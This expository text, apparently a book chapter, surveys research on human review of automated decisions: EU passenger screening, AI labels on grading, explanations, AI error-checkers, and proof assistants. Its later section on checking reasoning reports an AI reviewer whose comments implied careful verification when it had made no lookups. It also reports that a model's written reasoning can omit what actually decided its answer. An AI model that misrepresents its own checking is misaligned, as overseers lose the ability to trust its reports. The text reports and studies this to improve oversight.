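Neither experiment shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to any answer they see first. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong by three points. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

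| Error in the proposed grade | Fair grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI ended up further from the fair grade. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.3 points, or 22%. They found no significant difference between the labels when the grade was too lenient.

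The AI label had a small effect compared with the error that remained under either label. A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would have been three points off, so teachers on average removed only about half of the error even when they thought a colleague had made it. The error was obvious, and they could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. They had only one exercise to grade, so neither the rarity of errors nor a heavy workload can explain the result. Real grading would be harder, but teachers would also know their students and have more at stake than in a survey.

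Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the difference in the harsh case to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because they asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague. The label had a clearer effect among teachers under 51 and those confident with technology, but the differences between some groups were too uncertain to show who is most susceptible.

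In the benefits office, a wrong flag is a harsh judgement of an honest claimant. If investigators behave like these teachers, they will be more willing to let that judgement stand when it comes from a machine. The call screeners in Allegheny County also had more trouble correcting risk scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

### Reviewers who give a system too little weight

Reviewers can also rely on a system too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, warns of this "algorithmic aversion" as well as automation bias. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such aversion in an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists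 gave them too little weight. Information about the patient's circumstances, which the AI did not have, did help the radiologists.

This result is compatible with the mammogram experiment because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately supplied many wrong suggestions and measured how often radiologists followed them, while Agarwal and colleagues measured how well radiologists used the predictions overall. The same person can ignore good advice in one case and follow bad advice in the next, so a general instruction to trust the system less would lead reviewers to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

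A reviewer who changes their mind after seeing the system's answer may be correcting an oversight rather than showing bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training explained why they had revised their ratings of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own judgement. The two reasons were about equally common. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may have become surer without looking at the image again.

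Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists mistakenly treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both drew partly on the same facts. An investigator could make the same mistake with Maria Lopez's joined record by counting the undeclared wages and the high score as two reasons to suspect fraud, although the score is high only because of the wages. More time with the record or more distrust of the model would not help, because the record appears to confirm the score.

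## Human review of people flagged by data mining

EU countries search the booking records of air passengers for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Software flags some passengers, and by law a member of staff must check every flag before the police or another authority acts on it, although the critics doubt this kind of review.

A booking record, or passenger name record (PNR), contains what a passenger told the airline or travel agent. It always has a name and an itinerary, and it may include contact details, the method of payment and the amount of luggage. Airlines do not have to check any of it. Under a 2016 directive, which countries had to put into national law by May 2018, airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each country one or two days before a flight.

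The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviewed the first two years, describes two kinds of search. In one, software compares passengers with lists of people and documents the authorities are looking for. The lists include national watch lists, Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents, and the Schengen Information System, which European police forces and border guards share. In the other, software looks for bookings that fit criteria set in advance, which analysts derive from past investigations. One example is a last-minute ticket paid for in cash on a route that drug smugglers use. This search can pick out people the police have never heard of.

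Staff must review every match individually and by hand, whichever search produced it. They either discard the match or confirm it and pass it to the police, customs or another authority.

### Four flags in five dropped

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers the software flagged | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers the reviewers passed on | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flags the reviewers dropped | 84% | 81% |

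For every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged about 5,900 and the reviewers passed on about 1,100. They dropped the other 4,800.

The European Commission takes these figures to mean that the system is well targeted, because it leaves nearly all travellers alone. Campaigners consider the system usually wrong. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* puts the share of people falsely identified at five in six. That is close to the share of flags that reviewers dropped, but a dropped flag is not necessarily false.

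The reviewers were clearly not approving whatever the software gave them, but the published percentages don't show whether they dropped the right flags. The table below gives three invented accounts of the 5,900 flags, each of which would produce those percentages.

| | Reviewers sort the flags perfectly | Reviewers often cannot confirm a correct flag | Reviewers drop flags at random |
|---|---|---|---|
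| Correct flags among the 5,900 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 590 |
| Correct flags passed on | 1,100 | 800 | 110 |
| Wrong flags passed on | 0 | 300 | 990 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 47% | 81% |

In the last column, reviewers reject 81% of flags without reading anything, so they catch 81% of the wrong flags but also discard 81% of the correct ones.

The middle column is realistic in one respect, because many real bookings lack a date of birth. Without one, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a passenger with a common name is the person on the list. One country told the European Commission that its staff had to discard a large majority of matches because such details were missing. Some of the discarded matches may have been correct.

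Reviewers also discard some matches that identify the right person. The Schengen Information System covers offences that are too minor for the directive, and its entries do not always make the offence clear. A reviewer may confirm that a passenger is the wanted person and still have to drop the match because the law does not allow the unit to use booking records for that offence.

A flag that a reviewer passes on may also be wrong. Someone still has to question the passenger, search the luggage or open an investigation. The results would show which column is closest to the truth, but in some countries the units hear little about them. Police and other authorities cite confidentiality and data protection, and many investigations are still open long after the flight.

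The European Commission describes some successes, including a previously unknown passenger who was carrying 4 kg of heroin and whose booking fitted criteria drawn up after other smugglers were arrested. National authorities supplied such cases as examples, so they show that some flags are correct but not how many. Even the four-in-five figure is approximate, because countries compiled their statistics in different ways and some covered far more flights than others.

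### Matching a name and matching a pattern

A second record can resolve most cases of mistaken identity, as in Maria Lopez's case. A reviewer with passengers' passport details could compare dates of birth and clear almost everyone who merely shares a name with someone on a watch list. The reviewer would not need to know how the software works.

A computer could do the same. The European Commission expects that many of the matches staff now check by hand would not arise if bookings included more details, especially the date of birth. Like the benefits office's stricter joining rule, this would remove the errors all at once instead of one by one.

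It also means the reviewers deserve only part of the credit for dropping four out of five flags, because cruder matching produces more wrong flags to drop. If airlines supplied better data, reviewers would probably drop a smaller share even if they were just as careful.

Flags based on criteria are harder to check. A reviewer can confirm that a passenger paid cash the day before the flight, but this only repeats what the software found. The reviewer needs to know whether the passenger is smuggling drugs, which no register records.

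Other evidence may help a reviewer assess a flag. In one case, the criteria flagged a passenger as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp. An analysis of past trips found that the passenger had often travelled to the same place while trying to hide the final destination, and the authorities later confirmed a link to a violent extremist organisation. The travel history added information that the first flag did not contain, but it could not have shown what the passenger did on arrival.

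The published percentages combine matches against lists with matches against criteria. Some countries had barely begun to use criteria by 2020, so most of the dropped flags probably came from lists. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers judge patterns, which is closer to the task in ordinary data mining.

### The court's reliance on reviewers

In 2017 a Belgian human-rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law implementing the directive. The court referred ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the directive in June 2022, but only on a narrow reading.

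According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the judges noted the "fairly substantial number" of false positives in 2018 and 2019. They concluded that whether the system is suitable for its purpose "depends essentially on" the proper functioning of the manual check. The European Commission had cited the same percentages in the system's favour.

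The court required countries to set clear and precise rules that give reviewers objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula set out further requirements in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). Units must document their reviews, and when a reviewer's result differs from the software's, the reviewer's takes precedence.

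With written criteria and records, a supervisor can compare two reviewers who reached opposite results on the same match and see where they disagreed. Reviewers who agree can still both be wrong, since both could apply the criteria correctly to an innocent booking that looks suspicious.

The court also wants reviewers to verify that the software does not discriminate, directly or indirectly. This is hard to check one match at a time. A passenger's address, for example, can stand in for religion or ethnic origin. If a rule flags too many people from one district, each flag may look reasonable, and a reviewer can see the pattern only by comparing many flags.

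The court also restricted the software used for the search by criteria. Units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court reasoned that it might be impossible to tell why such a system had produced a match, and that passengers could then lose their right to an effective legal remedy.

The judges took the critics' premise about opacity seriously and required a process that people can follow. A reviewer who sees that a flag rests on a cash payment, a late booking and a particular route can at least look for an innocent explanation. The criteria must also take account of evidence both for and against a passenger.

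Verfassungsblog notes that it is unclear how far the ban reaches. Suppose a unit trains a model once on past cases, has staff approve the result and never lets it change. The court's wording seems to allow this model because it cannot modify its own criteria. But its matches could be just as hard to explain as those of a model that can, so the court's reason for the ban would still apply.

### Too few offenders among too many passengers

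Thönnes and Vavoula object that the court did not address a deeper problem. The directive has countries look for a very small number of offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers a year. If one passenger in 100,000 were an offender, rules that flagged every offender and only 0.5% of everyone else would flag 500 innocent people for each offender. Better instructions for reviewers cannot change that ratio. According to Verfassungsblog, the point came up at the hearing, but the judgment does not state how many false matches would be too many.

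The scholars doubt that staff who face thousands of false matches can review each one properly. They also warn of "selective adherence", in which people follow a machine's advice more readily when it fits their own prejudices. Reviewers would then clear false matches less often for passengers from groups they distrust. The police who receive the flags may share the prejudice and fail to correct the reviewers' mistakes.

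The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) made a similar objection years before the directive. It accepted that data mining often works well against consumer fraud, where companies have highly structured records and keep improving their methods through constant use. But terrorists try to hide their behaviour, and investigators know little about which patterns would reveal them. Combining good records with poor ones makes the data worse still.

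The council's committee expected significant rates of false positives even in well-managed programmes. It called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then in use, and recommended that agencies evaluate each system before deploying it and regularly afterwards.

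The EU system is less ambitious than the one the committee rejected. Its software selects people for a further check and does not declare anyone a terrorist. It also covers crimes such as drug smuggling, for which the police have many more past cases to learn from. The base-rate objection is strongest against criteria aimed at terrorism. Watch lists produce many false matches, which take up reviewers' time, but reviewers can usually settle each one with a date of birth.

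Many countries have been slow to apply the judgment. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* reported that some had started to adapt but there was "still a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, reissued the statement in July 2026 with only an editorial change to a footnote.

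Governments have complained mostly about a different part of the ruling, which restricts the screening of flights within the EU. Kuşkonmaz (2026) reports in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* that most countries found it technically and organisationally difficult to select particular flights, and that some called for an amended directive or a new law. Screening fewer flights would at least give reviewers fewer false matches to clear.

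A newer EU regulation on collecting passport details for law enforcement could help more, because those details include the date of birth, which many bookings lack.

### Fraud findings and faces

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, often without any human decision. The state later re-examined the cases and found that the great majority of the fully automated accusations were wrong. Accusations in which an employee had some part were wrong less often, but a large share were still wrong.

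The difference does not measure how many errors the employees prevented, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and "some part" could mean anything from investigating a claim to completing one step in its processing. But the second group shows that an agency can involve its staff and still make a great many false accusations.

When someone applies for a passport, face recognition software can search existing photographs for the same face, in case the person already has a passport under another name. It shows an officer the closest candidates, and the officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, passport officers who did this work were no better at it than untrained students, and both groups made many errors. Specially trained facial examiners did considerably better.

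The task is hard partly because the software is good at finding similar faces. In a large enough collection, the wrong candidates will be lookalikes, so none of them will be easy for the officer to reject. The officer also judges from the same photographs that the software used, so a second look adds no new information, unlike checking a date of birth when two people share a name.

Practice does not necessarily help people who seldom learn whether they were right, which may be one reason the passport officers' experience gave them no advantage. Staff in a Passenger Information Unit are in a similar position when the police do not report back. The examiners' advantage may come from their training, from a talent for faces that led them into the job, or both.

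### The cases that nobody flagged

All these reviewers see only what the software selects. In 2019 that left out 99.4% of the passengers whose records the units collected.

Some of the omissions result from faulty or missing data. Airlines send records with misspelt names, surnames with "Mr" attached and e-mail addresses in the field for payment details, and the units' software may be unable to read them. In some countries, travel agents and tour operators make up to half of all bookings, and they usually give the airline little more than a name, so criteria based on payment cannot be applied. A reviewer could judge every flag correctly without noticing these problems.

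In the American food-assistance programme SNAP, each state looks for such errors by auditing a random sample of recipient households every month, whether or not anything about them looks suspicious. Auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances, then work out what the payment should have been. Because the sample is random, it gives an estimate of the errors in all payments.

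*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used results from these audits to simulate three ways of checking cases before the state pays.

- An AI system reads each file and flags specific discrepancies for a reviewer.
- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search them from the top.
- Reviewers check the AI's flags first, then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

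The AI system could detect that a caseworker had copied a wage wrongly from a payslip. It could not detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file would contain no evidence of it.

A new law will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if errors reach 6% of the benefits they pay out. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at or above that level. Checking AI flags alone brought 19 of them below it, searching by risk alone brought 25 below it, and the combined method brought 26 below it. In jurisdictions where searching by risk alone and the combined method both succeeded, searching by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much.

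In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of errors that the AI could detect while the state was still above 6%. The combined method worked there because reviewers went on to check unflagged cases. It narrowly failed in the District of Columbia, partly because reviewers checked only the flagged item in each flagged case.

These results from Chohlas-Wood assume that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of its flags are correct and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Nobody has measured these rates in practice. AI flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on how broad a range of errors the AI was assumed to detect.

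The same rates also show why the quality of the flags is a poor guide to the errors that remain. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 households have a payment error, and 400 of those errors come from undisclosed income.

| | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| Errors the AI can detect | 600 |
| Detectable errors the AI flags | 480 |
| Flagged errors the reviewers correct | 384 |
| Errors that remain in unflagged cases | 520 |
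| All errors that remain | 616 |

More than 60% of all the errors would remain, but a manager who looked only at the flags would see that four in five were correct and that reviewers had fixed most of the real errors among them. If auditors thoroughly investigated 500 randomly chosen unflagged cases, they would find about 28 errors, showing that roughly one unflagged payment in 18 was wrong.

This sample has to be random. The combined method also searches unflagged cases, but it starts with those the model rates as risky, so its findings would not give a fair estimate for the rest. Even a random sample covers only the group it comes from. SNAP's sample of households that receive benefits, for example, does not include families whom a state wrongly turned away.

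Sampling of this kind suits benefit claims but does not work well for air passengers. If one in every 100,000 unflagged passengers were an offender the software had missed, investigators would have to question and search about 300,000 people, without evidence against them, for a 95% chance of finding one offender. The 2022 judgment also forbids units to keep every passenger's records for more than six months, which protects travellers but limits how far back anyone can trace an offender the software missed.

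A unit can check its watch-list searches more easily. Once it has passport details for the passengers on a flight, it can run the search again and count the wanted people it missed because of errors in their bookings. This would not find anyone travelling on false papers. A unit cannot check its criteria this way because they have no list to search against, so it can learn what they miss only from offenders who are discovered in some other way.

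## Whether explanations, AI checkers and formal proofs help reviewers

The critics assume that the reviewer works without help, but software can do part of the job. It can show which facts led to a score, which might make up for the model's opacity. An AI system can read a long document in minutes and list its errors. In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a proof assistant can check every step of an argument. The value of the review then depends on what is left for the person to check and how hard that is.

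### Seeing how a model works

Developers can explain a model by keeping it simple enough to display in full, or by having a second program estimate which features most affected a particular output. In the benefits office, an investigator might learn from either kind of explanation that undeclared wages contributed most to a claimant's score.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the first approach in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. All participants saw the model's predictions, which were the same either way, but only some saw these amounts.

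One apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment much too high. Participants who could see how the model worked stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 other people and more typical American prices. Yet participants who could see how the simplest model worked did understand it better, since they guessed its predictions more accurately.

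The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and two later experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. The message told people where to look but didn't explain the model, and someone had to know in advance which apartments were unusual.

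*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of individual outputs with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, because earlier studies had used an AI that was much better than people. In one of those studies, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Any explanation that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise its mistakes.

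On the beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes there.

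Explanations could leave overall accuracy unchanged and still weaken review. As an invented example, suppose explanations make the benefits office's reviewer accept more of the 2,000 flags, whether the flags are right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 400 | 240 | 200 |
| Correct flags rejected, out of 1,600 | 80 | 40 |
| Reviewer's mistakes of both kinds | 240 | 240 |
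| Wrong flags that take effect | 160 | 200 |

The reviewer is right about 88% of the flags in both columns, but with explanations 40 more people face a wrong accusation.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for both answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly because they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

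### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People may accept an AI's wrong answers because checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of being right, so an explanation will help if it makes checking much easier.

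They tested this with 731 people in a series of maze experiments. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

The highlighted route made no difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a highlighted line through a maze that size is quicker than solving it. Explanations that were harder to use, such as a written list of turns, did less to stop people accepting wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

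These results show that people will use an explanation to catch errors if it makes the errors easy to see, but not that ordinary explanations do this. The researchers made sure that every wrong route crossed a wall, but an explanation of a fraud score contains no such obvious sign of error. An investigator who reads that Maria Lopez's score is high because of undeclared wages of 31,400 learns only what the joined record already contains. If the explanation showed the claims entry beside the payroll entry, the investigator could compare the two dates of birth in seconds.

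A designer who knows which mistakes are likely can build such comparisons into the explanation, but the investigator still has to look for mistakes the designer did not expect.

### AI systems that look for errors

An AI checker gives the reviewer a list of suspected errors instead of an explanation. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built one from OpenAI's language model GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. The model's first pass listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradicted the text. A second pass removed items that looked like false alarms.

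The researchers picked 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially serious flag. They examined all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 300,000. The checker caught this without searching the web, evidently from what it had learned in training.

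To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. It found 60% of them, ranging from 67% of mistakes in mathematics to 54% of wrong cross-references. If it also found 60% of the real mistakes in the 60 papers, then those papers contained about 438, of which 263 were found and confirmed and about 175 were missed, or about three per paper. A reviewer using the checker would have to dismiss one flag in six and find those 175 mistakes without help.

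In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared eleven AI systems. The systems found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting something a reader would need. The best system found 71 of the new errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers published only the favorable results. None of the systems flagged the missing statements. A reviewer could find the gap by checking the paper against a list of what such a paper should contain, and should not leave this check to an AI system.

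Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when the systems' comments are pooled. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. All eleven systems together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, and some probably identify real faults in the original papers, but a reviewer who spent two minutes on each comment would need about 12 hours per paper. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain, because a language model matched comments to the planted errors and Litvak checked only some of the results.

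In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then ran twelve AI reviewers on both the altered and the clean copies. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. A low rate makes a short list of flags more useful, but AI systems also judged most of the flags in this experiment.

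Models differed widely in how many errors they found. One leading model found 60% of the planted errors and another found 12% when asked to write an ordinary referee report on the astrophysics papers. Two smaller systems trained specifically on peer reviews found almost none. An office that buys an "AI reviewer" therefore has to test that product, preferably on the kinds of errors the office expects.

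### Errors that the checkers share

A second AI system, like a second journal reviewer, is useful only to the extent that it catches errors the first misses. If both tend to miss the same errors, their agreement may mislead the person who relies on them.

In Litvak's results, the eleven systems together missed seven of the 100 errors. By a rough calculation, if their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1.5 in 10,000, so together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Several of the systems are versions of the same model, and some errors are harder for any reader to find. Pooling the systems' findings still raised the total from 71 to 93, but running the same model three times did not reveal further errors.

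The checker can also make the same mistakes as the system that produced the output. In the benefits office, a second model would probably give Maria Lopez's joined record a high score too, because it would receive the same false wages.

Giving the checker another source of evidence can reduce this problem. Zubeldia and colleagues included in their experiment a system they had built themselves. It retrieved the papers that an article cited and compared them with the article's claims. In astrophysics, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Another system, which could write and run its own calculations, found 91% of numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model with the same instructions but no tools.

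Retrieval gave no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, where several systems found between 58% and 60% of citation errors, apparently because the models' existing knowledge of that literature was better. Extra evidence helps most when it gives the checker new information, just as an investigator learns more from calling the employer than from looking at the score again.

### How much the checker checks

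An AI checker with access to good evidence may not use it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model review short financial briefs written by another. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, taken from filings published after the models' training data had been collected. The reviewing model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs and varied how many lookups the model could make.

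| Lookups allowed | Share of planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 (every figure) | 100% |

The model caught nothing without a lookup, because a wrong profit figure looks much like a right one. With one lookup, it found the error about twice as often as it would have by choosing a line at random. Each row covers only 25 faulty briefs, but the pattern supports the premise that a reviewer without an independent check can judge only how an output looks, and that this applies to this AI reviewer as well as to people.

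In another test, the model could make any number of lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. The actual share was 30%. When Lijo told the model this, no errors remained after its review. When he told it that only 3% of briefs were wrong, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure afterwards.

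People who search for rare targets also stop looking too early, but this model was following the costs and error rate in its instructions. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the figure. The problem was the false error rate, so whoever sets up such a checker has to find out how often the outputs are really wrong. That requires thoroughly auditing a random sample, including outputs the checker has passed.

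Lijo's study used one reviewing model, and the errors were planted. The model that wrote the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. By the sampling formula used earlier for defective records, its true error rate was below about 2% with 95% confidence, so checking every figure would not have been worthwhile at the stated costs, but nobody could have known this without first checking many briefs.

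### Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted

A language model can also write out reasoning to explain its answer. This reasoning is itself an output of the model and may leave out whatever decided the answer, so a reviewer can't rely on it to see how the model reached that answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning fully explains its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours one option. If the answer changes to match the hint but the reasoning never mentions it, the explanation is incomplete. A reviewer who sees only one version of the question cannot make this comparison.

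The financial briefs provide some evidence that a model's explanations only sometimes reflect how carefully it checked. When Lijo truthfully told the reviewing model that 2% of briefs were wrong, it usually did little or no checking. In every one of these reviews, it wrote out the comparison of costs, which matched what it did. In another test, he gave the model the false 3% figure and told it to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Someone who read only its comments might have thought it was being careful, so a reviewer should ask for the log of its lookups, which showed the lack of checking.

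People's approval is also a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful. For the law-school questions, a researcher on Bansal and colleagues' study wrote or condensed the explanations from a textbook and made up arguments for the wrong answers. These explanations could not have described how the AI reached its answer. Yet 63% of participants found the AI helpful when it came with one version of them, compared with 45% when it showed only its confidence.

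A model's stated reasoning can help a reviewer validate an output even if it does not describe how the model produced that output. If the model cites a textbook page to justify an answer, the reviewer can look up the page. If each step of a mathematical argument is valid, the conclusion follows regardless of how the model found it. However, the reviewer has to check the steps, and people may skip this because the argument seems plausible.

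### People and AI answering together

A reviewer could also question the AI about its answer or do some research before deciding. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches with OpenAI models from 2023. They used difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

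In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done slightly better by accepting the AI's original answers without any conversation.

Half of the participants first read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the AI had got wrong, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. Some participants caught errors by asking related questions until the AI contradicted itself. This method would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent.

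The second study gave people more time and an independent source. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer and then did about 20 minutes of research online, without using other AI tools. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which the AI had written to help them check its answer.

| | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% |
| People with the AI's answer and web research | 74% |
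| People with the AI's answer, web research and its list of points | 73% |
| People with web research only | 73% |

Together, the 106 participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and ended up no more accurate than the AI. Their research made them more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues offered the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but it did not prevent this. The researchers think people took confirming any detail as support for the whole answer. For example, someone who confirmed that the AI had quoted a legal rule correctly might not have checked whether the rule applied to the case.

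The last row is only a rough comparison because it covers ten people, whom the researchers recruited separately. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers. People could therefore find many of the right answers with a search engine. A simple precaution might be to have reviewers research a question and record their own answer before they see the AI's.

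Earlier experiments gave more encouraging results. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on questions of general knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse results. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works well as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to recognise a bad argument.

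According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, combining 106 experimental studies published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. They tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. If people were better than the AI at the task, the combination usually did better than either alone, but if the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

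These averages compare people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone, so they don't mean that AI makes people worse at their work. They suggest that a human reviewer adds most when the reviewer has more information about the case than the system has. The call screeners in Allegheny County had this advantage because they had heard the calls. Recchia's participants did not, and the research they did was not enough to make up for it.

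### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in an exact formal language. Someone writes a statement in this language, and a person or an AI system supplies the proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

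Checking a formal proof with a kernel avoids most of the difficulties with human review. The kernel applies the same rules to the millionth step as to the first, however convincing the argument sounds. It also doesn't share the blind spots of a language model that wrote the proof, because it doesn't judge what looks likely. A reviewer can be confident that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions without reading the proof or knowing how the model found it. The kernel could contain a programming error, but it is small enough for experts to study, and a separately written checker can test the same proof.

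The reviewer still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, and subtraction within them stops at zero, so Lean can prove that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is correct under that definition, but it would mislead anyone who took the minus sign in its usual sense. Lean's standard library similarly defines the result of dividing by zero as zero.

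A statement can also contain assumptions that make it easier to prove. Suppose a theorem should cover every whole number, but its formal version covers only numbers that are both even and odd. No such number exists, so the formal version is true but establishes nothing about any whole number. The mistake is easy to see here, but in research mathematics the contradiction might lie in the combined effect of several conditions, each defined in a different file. Lean can list the basic axioms a proof relies on and will warn about unproved steps, but it cannot check whether a condition belongs in the theorem.

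Checking a formal statement therefore takes expert knowledge, but much less reading than checking the proof. The reviewer can test the definitions on simple cases. For a formal definition of a prime number, for example, the reviewer can have Lean confirm that 2, 3 and 5 satisfy it and that 1 and 4 do not. A definition could pass these tests and still be wrong for other numbers, so the reviewer also has to read it.

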